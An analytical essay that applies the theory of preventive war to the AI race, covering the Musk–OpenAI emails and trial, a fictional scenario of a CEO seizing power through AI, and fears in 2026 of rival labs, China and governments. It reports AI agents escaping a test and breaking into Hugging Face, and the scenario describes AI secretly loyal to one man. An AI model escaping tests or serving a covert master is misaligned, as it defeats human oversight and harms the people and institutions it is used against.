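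Even if one side's AI could work eight times as long without help as its rival's, that side wouldn't be eight times as powerful, because power also depends on chips, factories, money, legal authority and whether anyone has put the AI to use. Time horizons can rank two models, but they don't measure how much power the difference gives. A threefold lead might be decisive if it crossed some threshold, such as the ability to break into every rival's network, but otherwise it might matter very little.

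The measure also covers some abilities much better than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Planning or resisting a seizure of power presumably takes more of this kind of judgement than writing code does.

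The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. This matters less when comparing two labs, because the same error would affect both.

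AI also does not yet seem to be speeding up its own development much, at least at one leading company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If that holds across the industry, a leading lab can't yet rely on AI to pull away from its rivals, and the sudden shift in power that the argument depends on is further off.

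Google has since sounded less cautious. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports an interview from late November in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. He meant AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors. Both statements can be true, since AI might greatly help researchers without yet changing the overall speed of progress. An executive also has more reason to sound impressive in an interview than in a safety report.

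An outsider would find it hard to settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the same issue at another leading lab, with unusual access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was confidential and could speed up other developers. This is sensible for a company in a race, but it keeps rivals from seeing how quickly Anthropic is moving, so the assumption that both sides know the odds is false here.

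### A chief executive whose window is closing

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes a chief executive who acts on this kind of reasoning. In July 2027 his fictional company, OpenBrain, has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers working around the clock. He expects superintelligence soon, and he expects the government to realise it is coming and either nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI for political ends.

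By August, officials are calling for more oversight. The chief holds them off by citing the race with China, but feels that his "window" to act is closing. He gives orders to make the company's next AI systems secretly loyal to him, and puts off deciding whether he will ever use them.

Then, as the chief feared, the President sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the chief loses his special access and has to share decisions with officials. But the AI systems the committee relies on are already working for him. In 2028 he gets the government to merge the other American projects into his own, and over the following years he becomes the real ruler behind a series of ceremonial ones.

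His decision in August fits the preventive argument well. His power is at its peak, he expects it to fall sharply, and nobody is about to attack him. He fears the place he would have under the new arrangements. The government couldn't easily reassure him. It might promise him a permanent say in how the technology is used, but a later administration could go back on it. Powell mentions that commitment problems can arise because one Congress can't bind the next, so the rule of law doesn't remove the difficulty when the other party makes the laws. AI Futures gives the example of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the first atomic bomb and lost his security clearance once the government no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose nuclear proliferation.

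Other steps in the story look like ambition. AI Futures says that the chief wants a good future for humanity but also "likes being in control", and that in July both motives favor the same choice. By 2028 they no longer do. The other American labs are three to six months behind and aren't catching up, so he has no preventive reason to get rid of them. He gets rid of them because they limit what his AI can do without being detected. When he later replaces the President's advisers with his own people, there is no threat left to prevent.

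One way to separate the motives is to ask what would have happened if the government could have made a binding promise. In August 2027, a guaranteed seat on the committee might have satisfied a frightened man. By 2028 he had far more than that and kept going. But even in August, a frightened man who wanted only a fair share had other options, such as bargaining openly over the terms of oversight while the government still needed him.

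AI Futures does not offer the story as a prediction. It assumes that the chief is power-hungry and that one company and one country are far ahead. It also assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, but that nobody can reliably check what those goals are. It admits that these last two assumptions are hard to reconcile, and that the chief may need to be unreasonably confident, because a loyal AI would look the same as one that was using him.

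Members of the team put the chance that a company chief uses AI to become dictator at anywhere from 2% to 20%, if AI itself doesn't take over first. They think the chance is higher if small groups of conspirators are included. These are guesses, and they cover every motive, so they don't show how often fear of losing power would be the reason. The scenario assumes the chief is hungry for power, so it isn't evidence that real executives are.

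### Why the leader can be tempted as well as the laggard

It may seem odd that the strongest company in the world would feel threatened. But the rule compares a side's chance of winning today with its chance tomorrow, and the size of today's chance doesn't matter by itself. With the same costs of 0.1 each:

| Situation | Chance now | Chance later | Fighting now is worth | Most the rival would leave you later | Better choice |
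|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader about to lose its lead | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Attack |
| Laggard about to be shut out | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.15 | Attack |
| Laggard falling behind slowly | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Wait |

A laggard about to be shut out attacks, even though it will probably lose, because it expects to have almost nothing later. A leader attacks because its advantage is temporary. Its rivals may be catching up, someone may soon steal its models, or the government may soon step in. OpenBrain's chief is ahead of every other lab but is losing ground to the government.

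If two sides agree about the odds, only one of them can be declining, since one side's loss is the other's gain. But when neither can see the other's work, each may think that it is the one declining. The leader in the table might believe that the laggard is about to catch up, while the laggard believes that the leader is about to pull away. Each then has a reason to attack, even though they can't both be right.

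Keeping up is also expensive. Powell describes this as a separate reason for war, since a state may decide that trying to remove a threat once would cost less than deterring a rival forever. A lab or a country that must spend enormous sums every year to stay level could be tempted to do the same, even if the balance of power never shifted.

### Not knowing when the shift will come

No one in the AI race knows when, or whether, a decisive shift will happen, and this can work in either direction.

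Doubt about whether the shift will happen is a reason to wait. Suppose there is a 40% chance that your odds will fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and otherwise they will stay the same. The expected fall is then 0.16, less than the combined cost of 0.2. Patell and Guest make a similar point about America's adversaries, who may doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. If an adversary gave each of these an even chance and treated them as independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Even a drop from 0.6 to zero would then be an expected fall of only 0.075. Patell and Guest add that adversaries might expect any American advantage to be temporary, which is another reason to wait.

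Leaders also have more reason to wait if they can learn something by waiting. A leader who expects to see the shift coming can hold off until the evidence is clearer, and may find that there was nothing to fear.

A leader who is fairly sure that the window for acting will close, but doesn't know when, may get no warning before it does. If the window has a 10% chance of closing each month, the chance that it will still be open after six months is only about 53%. A leader who would have waited if the window were known to close in a year may therefore decide not to risk waiting.

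Recent forecasting has probably made people more nervous about dates. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too low, because the best measured horizon had risen from about five hours to about twelve in two and a half months. She didn't take the twelve-hour figure literally, since the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. People could cite that range as a reason for calm because it is so wide, or as a reason for fear because its upper end is so high.

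Uncertainty may also favour half-measures. In August, OpenBrain's chief could keep open the option of taking over the world without deciding whether to use it. This seemed easy to do and easy to deny, and he could tell himself that he would make the real decision later.

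## Did fear of a rival drive the fight for control of OpenAI?

OpenBrain's chief is fictional, but OpenAI's founders really did fight over who should control it, and they put many of their reasons in writing. Elon Musk, one of the founders and the head of Tesla and SpaceX, later sued OpenAI and two other founders, Altman and Greg Brockman, and the case made years of private emails public. Most of the emails were written years before the lawsuit, so they are better evidence of motive than what the same people told a jury in 2026.

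### A laboratory founded against Google

On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that nobody could realistically stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on the world's behalf. This is an early example of the race narrative, the argument that if someone is going to build AI, "it had better be us". Altman wanted to be first within the rules, and said the project would support all regulation.

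A month later he proposed the first plan for keeping AI out of one company's control, under which five men from the technology industry would govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. They would use the technology "for the good of the world", and would decide among themselves what that meant when it wasn't obvious. Musk answered "Agree on all".

Musk says he helped found OpenAI because of a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. According to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Musk told the jury that Page would not have minded AI wiping out all humans as long as AI survived, and that Page called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk then asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source nonprofit. He also said Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time, the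 Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports.

This is Musk's version, told eleven years later, but the emails show that he was frightened early on. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google had bought two years before, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its philosophy was "one mind to rule the world". Much of this fear was about DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis. Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*, a copy of an article Hayden Field wrote for The Verge during the trial, reports Brockman's testimony that Musk was "fixated" on Hassabis. Brockman recalled that Musk's first question at one dinner was whether Hassabis was evil.

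The founders' original safeguard was openness, since a technology that everyone has can't make one person a ruler, but it didn't last long. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI announced itself, Hassabis wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, the founder who led OpenAI's research, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer. He said the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". If OpenAI was going to keep its most important work to itself, it mattered a great deal who controlled it.

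### What Musk asked for in 2017

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI had 55 employees, and its founders had decided that they needed far more money than donors would give. Sutskever estimated that AGI would take up to $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI's account of what followed, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (2024), includes many of the emails. Musk and the other founders agreed that the next step was a company that could take investment.

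They were thinking about China as well as Google. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman replied with a plan to replace the nonprofit with a for-profit company in 2018 and then, at some unknown date, with a government project.

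By OpenAI's account, Musk then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. In his email of 13 September, though, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted to appoint four directors while the other founders appointed three, and expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people. On a board of 16, his four directors would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. He added that if everyone they had asked to join the board was against them, "we should probably lose".

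This is not a demand to rule for ever, but whether his control would fade depended largely on him. Under his proposal, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. With four seats out of seven, Musk's side could have turned down every candidate. (Two of the other founders acting together could have done the same.)

At the trial, both sides addressed the difference between intending to give up control and having to. Ortutay's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that his majority would have shrunk as new shareholders came in, just as his stake in Tesla has fallen to about 15%. OpenAI replied that he never gave any assurance of this. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign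 a contract saying so.

This looks like the commitment problem from the previous section, except that Musk could have bound himself, at least on paper, because courts enforce shareholder agreements. A rising state can't do that because no court stands above it. If Altman's testimony is accurate, Musk chose not to bind himself, which is a better reason for distrust than a rival state's inability to do so. A contract might have offered less protection once AGI existed, but it would still have offered some.

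### Brockman and Sutskever refuse

On 20 September 2017 Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email, signed by him and Brockman, with the subject "Honest Thoughts". Sutskever and Brockman had been close to a final commitment the day before, but now wrote that they had made a mistake. They had never seriously considered what Musk's control would mean if the project worked, because thinking about success had seemed too hubristic.

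They told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he didn't want to control it, but the negotiation had convinced them that control was extremely important to him. They pointed out that he hated being a chief executive but insisted on being one so that everyone would know he was in charge. They feared that he would keep his power even if he didn't currently intend to.

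They then used Musk's own fear to argue against his proposal: "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." They argued that nobody should therefore create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially as they could design one that ruled this out.

Musk had told Sutskever and Brockman that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to AGI it would matter far more than any individual. In 2017 Musk needed Sutskever's research and Brockman's engineering, but a few years later he might not, and a threat to resign would then be empty. They were in the position of the declining side in Fearon's account of war, and could see that any terms they accepted would be hard to renegotiate. They turned down the deal, which broke no rule but lost them a patron.

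They had doubts about Altman too. They wrote that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", meaning what he was trying to achieve. His stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed, and they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. But they also credited him with standing his ground on the long-term control of AGI, a question they admitted they had been ready to ignore because they expected to make money within two or three years.

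Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw". He would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. So Musk had a commitment problem of his own, since he feared that they would take his money and reputation and leave once they no longer needed him. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit, but told Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and the others, that he had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever.

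### The moves nobody made

A few weeks later Brockman and Sutskever had the chance to act before Musk, who seemed likely to start a competitor inside Tesla. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) says that the founders privately considered removing him from the board. It prints Brockman's journal for November 2017, in which he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out" and that they had a "great position of power" that could disappear very quickly.

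This is close to the reasoning of a leader who sees the chance to act disappearing, but Sutskever and Brockman didn't remove Musk. Sutskever felt that removing him would be morally wrong, and Brockman wrote in his journal that taking the nonprofit from Musk and converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers used the same journal against Brockman, as evidence that the founders had hidden their wish for a for-profit company. Whichever reading is right, two people who expected their position to weaken, and who distrusted the man likely to gain, decided to wait. It helped that waiting wasn't very dangerous, since the worst they expected was a well-funded competitor.

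In January 2018 Musk told the other founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to merge OpenAI into Tesla, which had the cash to compete. They refused again, and he left the board in February.

The most openly preventive message in the record came from Zilis. In 2018, according to Digitpatrox, she wrote to Musk that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". She said she wasn't a malicious person but felt it was irresponsible not to find a way to slow Hassabis or change his path. She passed on rumours that some of his colleagues met without their phones in a London coffee shop so he couldn't listen in. Musk answered that he doubted he could slow Hassabis in any meaningful way.

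Her message contains several steps of the argument for seizing control: a prize that decides the future, a rival about to win it, and a duty to stop him. She didn't say there what she had in mind, which could have been as ordinary as hiring away his staff. The fear was intense, though partly based on gossip. It apparently came to nothing because Musk thought himself too weak to succeed against Hassabis.

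In a December 2018 email, Musk wrote that OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant compared with Google unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. PC Gamer quotes the email's conclusion that "humanity's future is in the hands of Demis". OpenAI had removed the name when it published the email. Musk also told the others always to overestimate their competitors. That may be good advice for deciding how hard to work, but it is poor advice for deciding whether a rival is dangerous enough to justify drastic action, because following it means overestimating the danger.

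Musk's forecast was wrong. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, raised billions and overtook Google. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026 to become DeepMind's chairman, as Google struggled to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Someone who shared Musk's fear could answer that Google might have dominated without OpenAI. That is possible, but it would justify founding a competitor, not giving one man control of it.

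### What the trial settled

Musk started an AI company, xAI, in 2023 and sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a promise to keep it a nonprofit. In 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. OpenAI said he was suing because he couldn't have unilateral control and wanted to hold back a competitor.

The testimony added more evidence about control than about fear of Google. Altman told the jury that the other founders had asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and that Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". Altman called this a "particularly hair-raising moment". OpenAI had given a similar account in January. Both accounts come from Musk's opponents, and neither comes from an email written at the time.

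On 18 May 2026 the court dismissed Musk's claims because he had filed them too late. The judge adopted the finding of a nine-member advisory jury, which had deliberated for two hours, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The jury did not rule on the merits, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). So the verdict doesn't establish whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise or who was trying to become a dictator.

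SecurityWeek observed during the trial that both sides said they wanted nobody to control AGI, and that each accused the other of trying to. Both sides also quoted selectively. Musk's court filing quoted him as wanting OpenAI to stay an essentially philanthropic endeavour, but in the fuller notes he asked how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", which are kinds of for-profit company. OpenAI complained about this, but its own 2024 summary had quoted Musk's "initial control" without the words about this changing quickly. It had also quoted the founders' doubts about Musk but not their doubts about Altman. Both omitted passages appeared only in the full email, further down the same page.

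### How much the fear explains

Fear of Google explains why OpenAI exists and why its founders were in such a hurry, but it explains much less about why Musk wanted to control the company.

If DeepMind had closed in the summer of 2017, Musk would probably have been less urgent about money, but he had other reasons to want control. By OpenAI's account, he said that he needed full control because he had suffered from not having it in the past, and that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Neither reason concerned Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind. Musk was also the largest donor, having given about $38 million, and it is not unusual for a main backer to ask for a majority. The best available evidence suggests that his fear was sincere, since he was writing about it at least a year before control was on offer. But that fear would lead him to seek four of the seven board seats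 only if he also believed he was the right person to hold them.

Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear of an AGI dictatorship. They drew the opposite conclusion from it because they feared he could become a dictator too. But they also cared about their own shares, and Altman, who backed them, wanted to be chief executive.

The founders negotiated, refused, resigned and sued, all lawfully, so the case is evidence about how the fear affects people, but not about whether it leads to coups. It also suggests that when seizure isn't possible, the fear creates more competitors. Worry about Google led to the founding of OpenAI, and the quarrel inside OpenAI helped lead to xAI. In 2016 Brockman had argued that many agents of roughly equal ability could keep a bad one in check, which would make another competitor welcome. But each new company is also one more rival for the others to fear. Axios'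 *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk told the jury that AI had to be kept from people trying to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company.

OpenAI's board did act suddenly when it fired its chief executive, Altman, in November 2023, but the reasons on record are about his conduct. Bloomberg reports that former directors blamed his behavior over time. They questioned his honesty and openness, and testified that he resisted their supervision. Sutskever, who had asked in 2017 what Altman was really after, said he had been considering his concerns for about a year before he and the other directors acted. The firing differs from a preemptive strike, since the directors were using a power that the company's rules gave them, and the testimony doesn't describe a fear that Altman was about to seize anything.

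Employees protested Altman's removal, he was back within five days, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. The board had the legal authority to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff. At an AI company that no longer needed most of its employees, the protest would have had far less effect.

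## Whom do people at AI companies fear in 2026?

OpenAI's founders wrote their 2017 emails without expecting strangers to read them. Nobody has released comparable private messages from 2026. People at AI companies have instead explained their fears in essays, petitions, testimony and interviews, mostly for officials, investors and the public. They have some reason to emphasize the fears that support what they want and to keep quiet about the rest.

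Some people at AI companies seem to fear AI itself more than any rival. Axios reports that in September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. For someone who thinks this, a rival is dangerous mainly because competition leaves less time to be careful.

### Other labs

In late July more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies signed a petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI does AI research, progress could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing the whole field. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed.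 The signers don't mention anyone seizing power in their joint statement.

The AI workers wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's help, but they weren't calling for a slowdown yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them and said that they "don't want a pause".

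Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone might be safer slowing down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. Some of the statement's signers seem to think their situation is closer to the stag hunt described earlier. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that the labs may need to coordinate. Common knowledge can be enough to bring about cooperation in a stag hunt, but it does little in a prisoner's dilemma, because a lab that learns everyone else will slow down also learns that it can pull ahead.

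The answer may depend on who is choosing. A researcher can honestly prefer a joint slowdown while the company's shareholders would rather win.

A lab can slow down alone, but probably not by much, or for long, without falling behind its rivals. OpenAI paused parts of its model development in the summer, after its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, whatever other companies did. But he thought that limits on the speed of progress needed the whole industry, and probably governments.

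In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that racing forward "at all costs" seems absurd to anyone who has taken in the stakes. But he also wrote that OpenAI had sought far more computing power from about 2017 because this was the only way to stay at the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. He now sees research on self-improving AI as the only way to stay there, although he doubts that speeding up is the right thing for researchers to do collectively. The best argument he knows for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other AI.

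This is a mild form of the race narrative. Pachocki says only that a lab which falls behind loses its influence, not that OpenAI would use AGI better than anyone else. He also worries about "extreme concentration of power", because a few people with a large computer may soon be able to do the work of thousands of experts. But he names no rival who would want that much power.

Others think OpenAI and Anthropic are part of the danger. Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon said he was leaving Anthropic rather than contribute to the race, and that neither company "is acting responsibly". Hubinger agreed about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best.

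A few leaders do say they fear their rivals' power. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that in July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented wide access to powerful AI as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, similarly fears a small group of gatekeepers. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

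These views serve the interests of the people who hold them. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, so more competitors mean more customers. But the views also weaken the case for seizing control, because someone who believes that several strong labs keep each other in check has no reason to want only one left.

### China

Company leaders and officials cite China as the rival when they explain why nobody can stop. On 8 September the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if they pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Amodei supports slowing down but rejects a pause, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives as one reason that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

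Anthropic had already argued this at length in May in *2028* (2026), a policy paper whose argument begins much as Forethought's does, with the worry that AI may free authoritarian rulers from needing people to carry out surveillance and repression. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and repress dissidents, and Anthropic expects whoever leads in AI to shape the rules for everyone. *2028* says that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws without help, the party could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

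Anthropic wants the US and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, achieved by tightening controls on chip exports and stopping Chinese labs from copying the abilities of American models. It warns that the chance to secure such a lead may not last. Export controls are ordinary law rather than a seizure of control, but the argument for preventive war also relies on the claim that an opportunity will soon pass.

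If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months in the US and China, a 12-month lead would let American models complete tasks about ten times as long as the best Chinese models could, and a 24-month lead would let them complete tasks about a hundred times as long. Anthropic thinks a big lead is safer than a close race, in which labs would skimp on testing to keep up and governments would be afraid to regulate. Amodei has told ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, that worrying about a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed".

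The Chinese government could easily see an American lead like that as the same threat Anthropic fears from China. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by saying that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had brought out a Gatling gun.

Anthropic also says that "race" is a misleading word, because there is no finish line after which one side has won for good. If so, the winner's advantage is less permanent than the argument for seizing control requires, and a side could survive being second for a while, which Bessent's remark rules out.

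The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticises Anthropic for combining two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety rules and that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more convincingly Anthropic argues that AI could be catastrophic, the more reason China has to see American labs as part of a national-security project and safety standards as a way to shut it out. Both governments may then pull their labs closer, confirming each other's suspicions. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, also in the Cairo Review, questions the view, popular among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins.

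*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* makes the weaker objection that authoritarianism is about how a state treats its own people and doesn't show that the state threatens others. This is true, but Anthropic also accuses the Chinese government of hacking companies and governments abroad.

Even some people who want to stop immediately share part of the fear. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that the US should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China kept racing anyway, he would want the US to resume as slowly as it could "without losing to China". He disagrees with Amodei more about whether to try for a deal before assuming the worst than about whether losing would be bad.

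Fear of a foreign rival can also be a reason to combine a country's AI development into one project. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Davidson accepts that a single national project could help with safety. But he says that pooling America's chips, researchers and data would put that project far ahead of any other and make it a lot easier for a small group inside it to stage a coup. Merging a country's labs to keep China from dominating the world could therefore make it easier for one of that country's own citizens to do so.

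### Their own government

In 2026, people at AI companies had a much more concrete reason to fear the state. Anthropic had put its AI model, Claude, into classified government systems on the conditions that nobody use it for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon reportedly objected to these conditions early in the year. According to the Cairo Review, the two sides disagreed about who decides how the model may be used. A lab can argue that its model should follow its developer's values, while a military customer can argue that a supplier should have no veto over lawful uses.

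Anthropic's two conditions cover watching citizens and bearing arms, jobs for which rulers still need willing people. A company that feared an AI-enabled coup by its own government would choose much the same conditions. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats them as part of Anthropic's brand, and they may well be that too.

In June Amodei published an essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* observes that the state comes across in it both as a legitimate protector and as a possible instrument of tyranny. Amodei wanted to restrain the government at home, with limits on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stronger privacy protections, and to strengthen it abroad through an alliance of democracies that would lead the world in AI.

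On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The models became available again on 1 July. Anthropic said the government believed it had learnt of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but maintained that the problem was limited and didn't justify such broad restrictions. The government gave no specifics. Press reports said that Amazon's cloud business, which hosts AI models, had alerted officials, and according to the Cairo Review, several agencies were probably involved. Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 because they thought it had similar capabilities.

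The government took Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, which no competitor could have done. The episode gives some support to chief executives who fear that the state will take control of AI. Anthropic complied, and less than four weeks after it got its models back, Amodei signed the petition asking the same government to help develop ways of slowing the whole field. Altman, who says that OpenAI researchers helped shape the petition, also wants the government, not any one company, to make decisions about slowing down. An executive can fear improvised government decisions and still consistently want a government that acts under clear rules.

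The Cairo Review expects Washington to start by demanding more information from AI labs, then put conditions on releases, and then build some of the models into military and intelligence work. It doesn't expect an outright takeover of a lab any time soon. Nationalisation would raise hard questions about compensation, antitrust law and the constitution, so it would become a serious option only if those steps failed or in a crisis. China's government has less need to own AI companies because it can already steer them in many ways, and a blunt takeover could drive away the engineers it depends on.

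If that forecast is right, nationalisation is less likely to provoke a desperate response than a chief executive might fear. As in Powell's work on war, a slow loss of power leaves time to bargain. A lab that submits to reporting this year and testing next year can negotiate at each step. The June order set a bad precedent for such bargaining because it came suddenly and under unsettled rules.

### What officials fear about the companies

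Officials have the opposite worry, that private firms will hold power that belongs to the public. The clearest case is the Pentagon's side of its dispute with Anthropic. If the armed forces depend on Claude and Anthropic can refuse certain uses, a company controls part of a military decision. Anthropic also strengthened the case for state control by withholding Mythos from the public. The Cairo Review argues that a lab concedes the main reason for governments to step in when it calls its own model too consequential for an ordinary release.

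Some politicians have begun to prepare for that. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as an early sign of contingency planning. In early June President Trump showed interest in public stakes in the leading labs, and his administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

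Others worry less about the companies' power than about their sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said that tech companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), the congressman says he is worried about models that escaped from testing and hacked real organisations, and he asks for mandatory rules. Neither accuses a company of wanting to rule. Karpf (2026), writing from outside government in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes closer to that fear. He agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race, and thinks that anyone who takes Amodei's warnings seriously should stop trusting him with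 so much power.

### Why one forecaster stopped trusting the "good guys"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, once thought the best way to stop bad people from seizing power with AGI was to make sure good people got there first. He explains why he changed his mind in the project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*.

He expects the first AGI to stay secret for some months. He guesses that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after they have it, and he expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer because they will fear a public backlash, faster racing by competitors and a government shutdown. They would probably tell the President, though, and say they needed help keeping the technology from China. If an employee then went public, the President would be more likely to regard the employee as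 a traitor than to heed the warning. A few dozen people would be left to judge whether the AI was safe and what to use it for.

Kokotajlo hopes that those few would share their power. But he points out that by then they may have made reckless decisions, and may fear being put on trial if they give up power. So they ask their AI how to avoid that. Nobody in this example wants to rule at first, but they keep power because they fear what others will do to them without it. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described. An amnesty might help, but whoever took over could revoke it.

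He had also opposed openness about AGI, because he thought that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He now thinks that they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will find out even if the American public doesn't. He notes that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress more successfully than from Stalin.

His change of mind weakens the premise that the rival's rule would be much worse than one's own. In the earlier example of two sides deciding whether to strike, this amounts to lowering the payoff for striking a peaceful rival and winning. Cutting that payoff from 95 to 80, with the other numbers unchanged, raises the chance of a rival attack needed to justify striking from about 11% to 33%. Someone can still believe that the Chinese Communist Party or a reckless competitor would rule badly, but can't assume that his own side would rule well.

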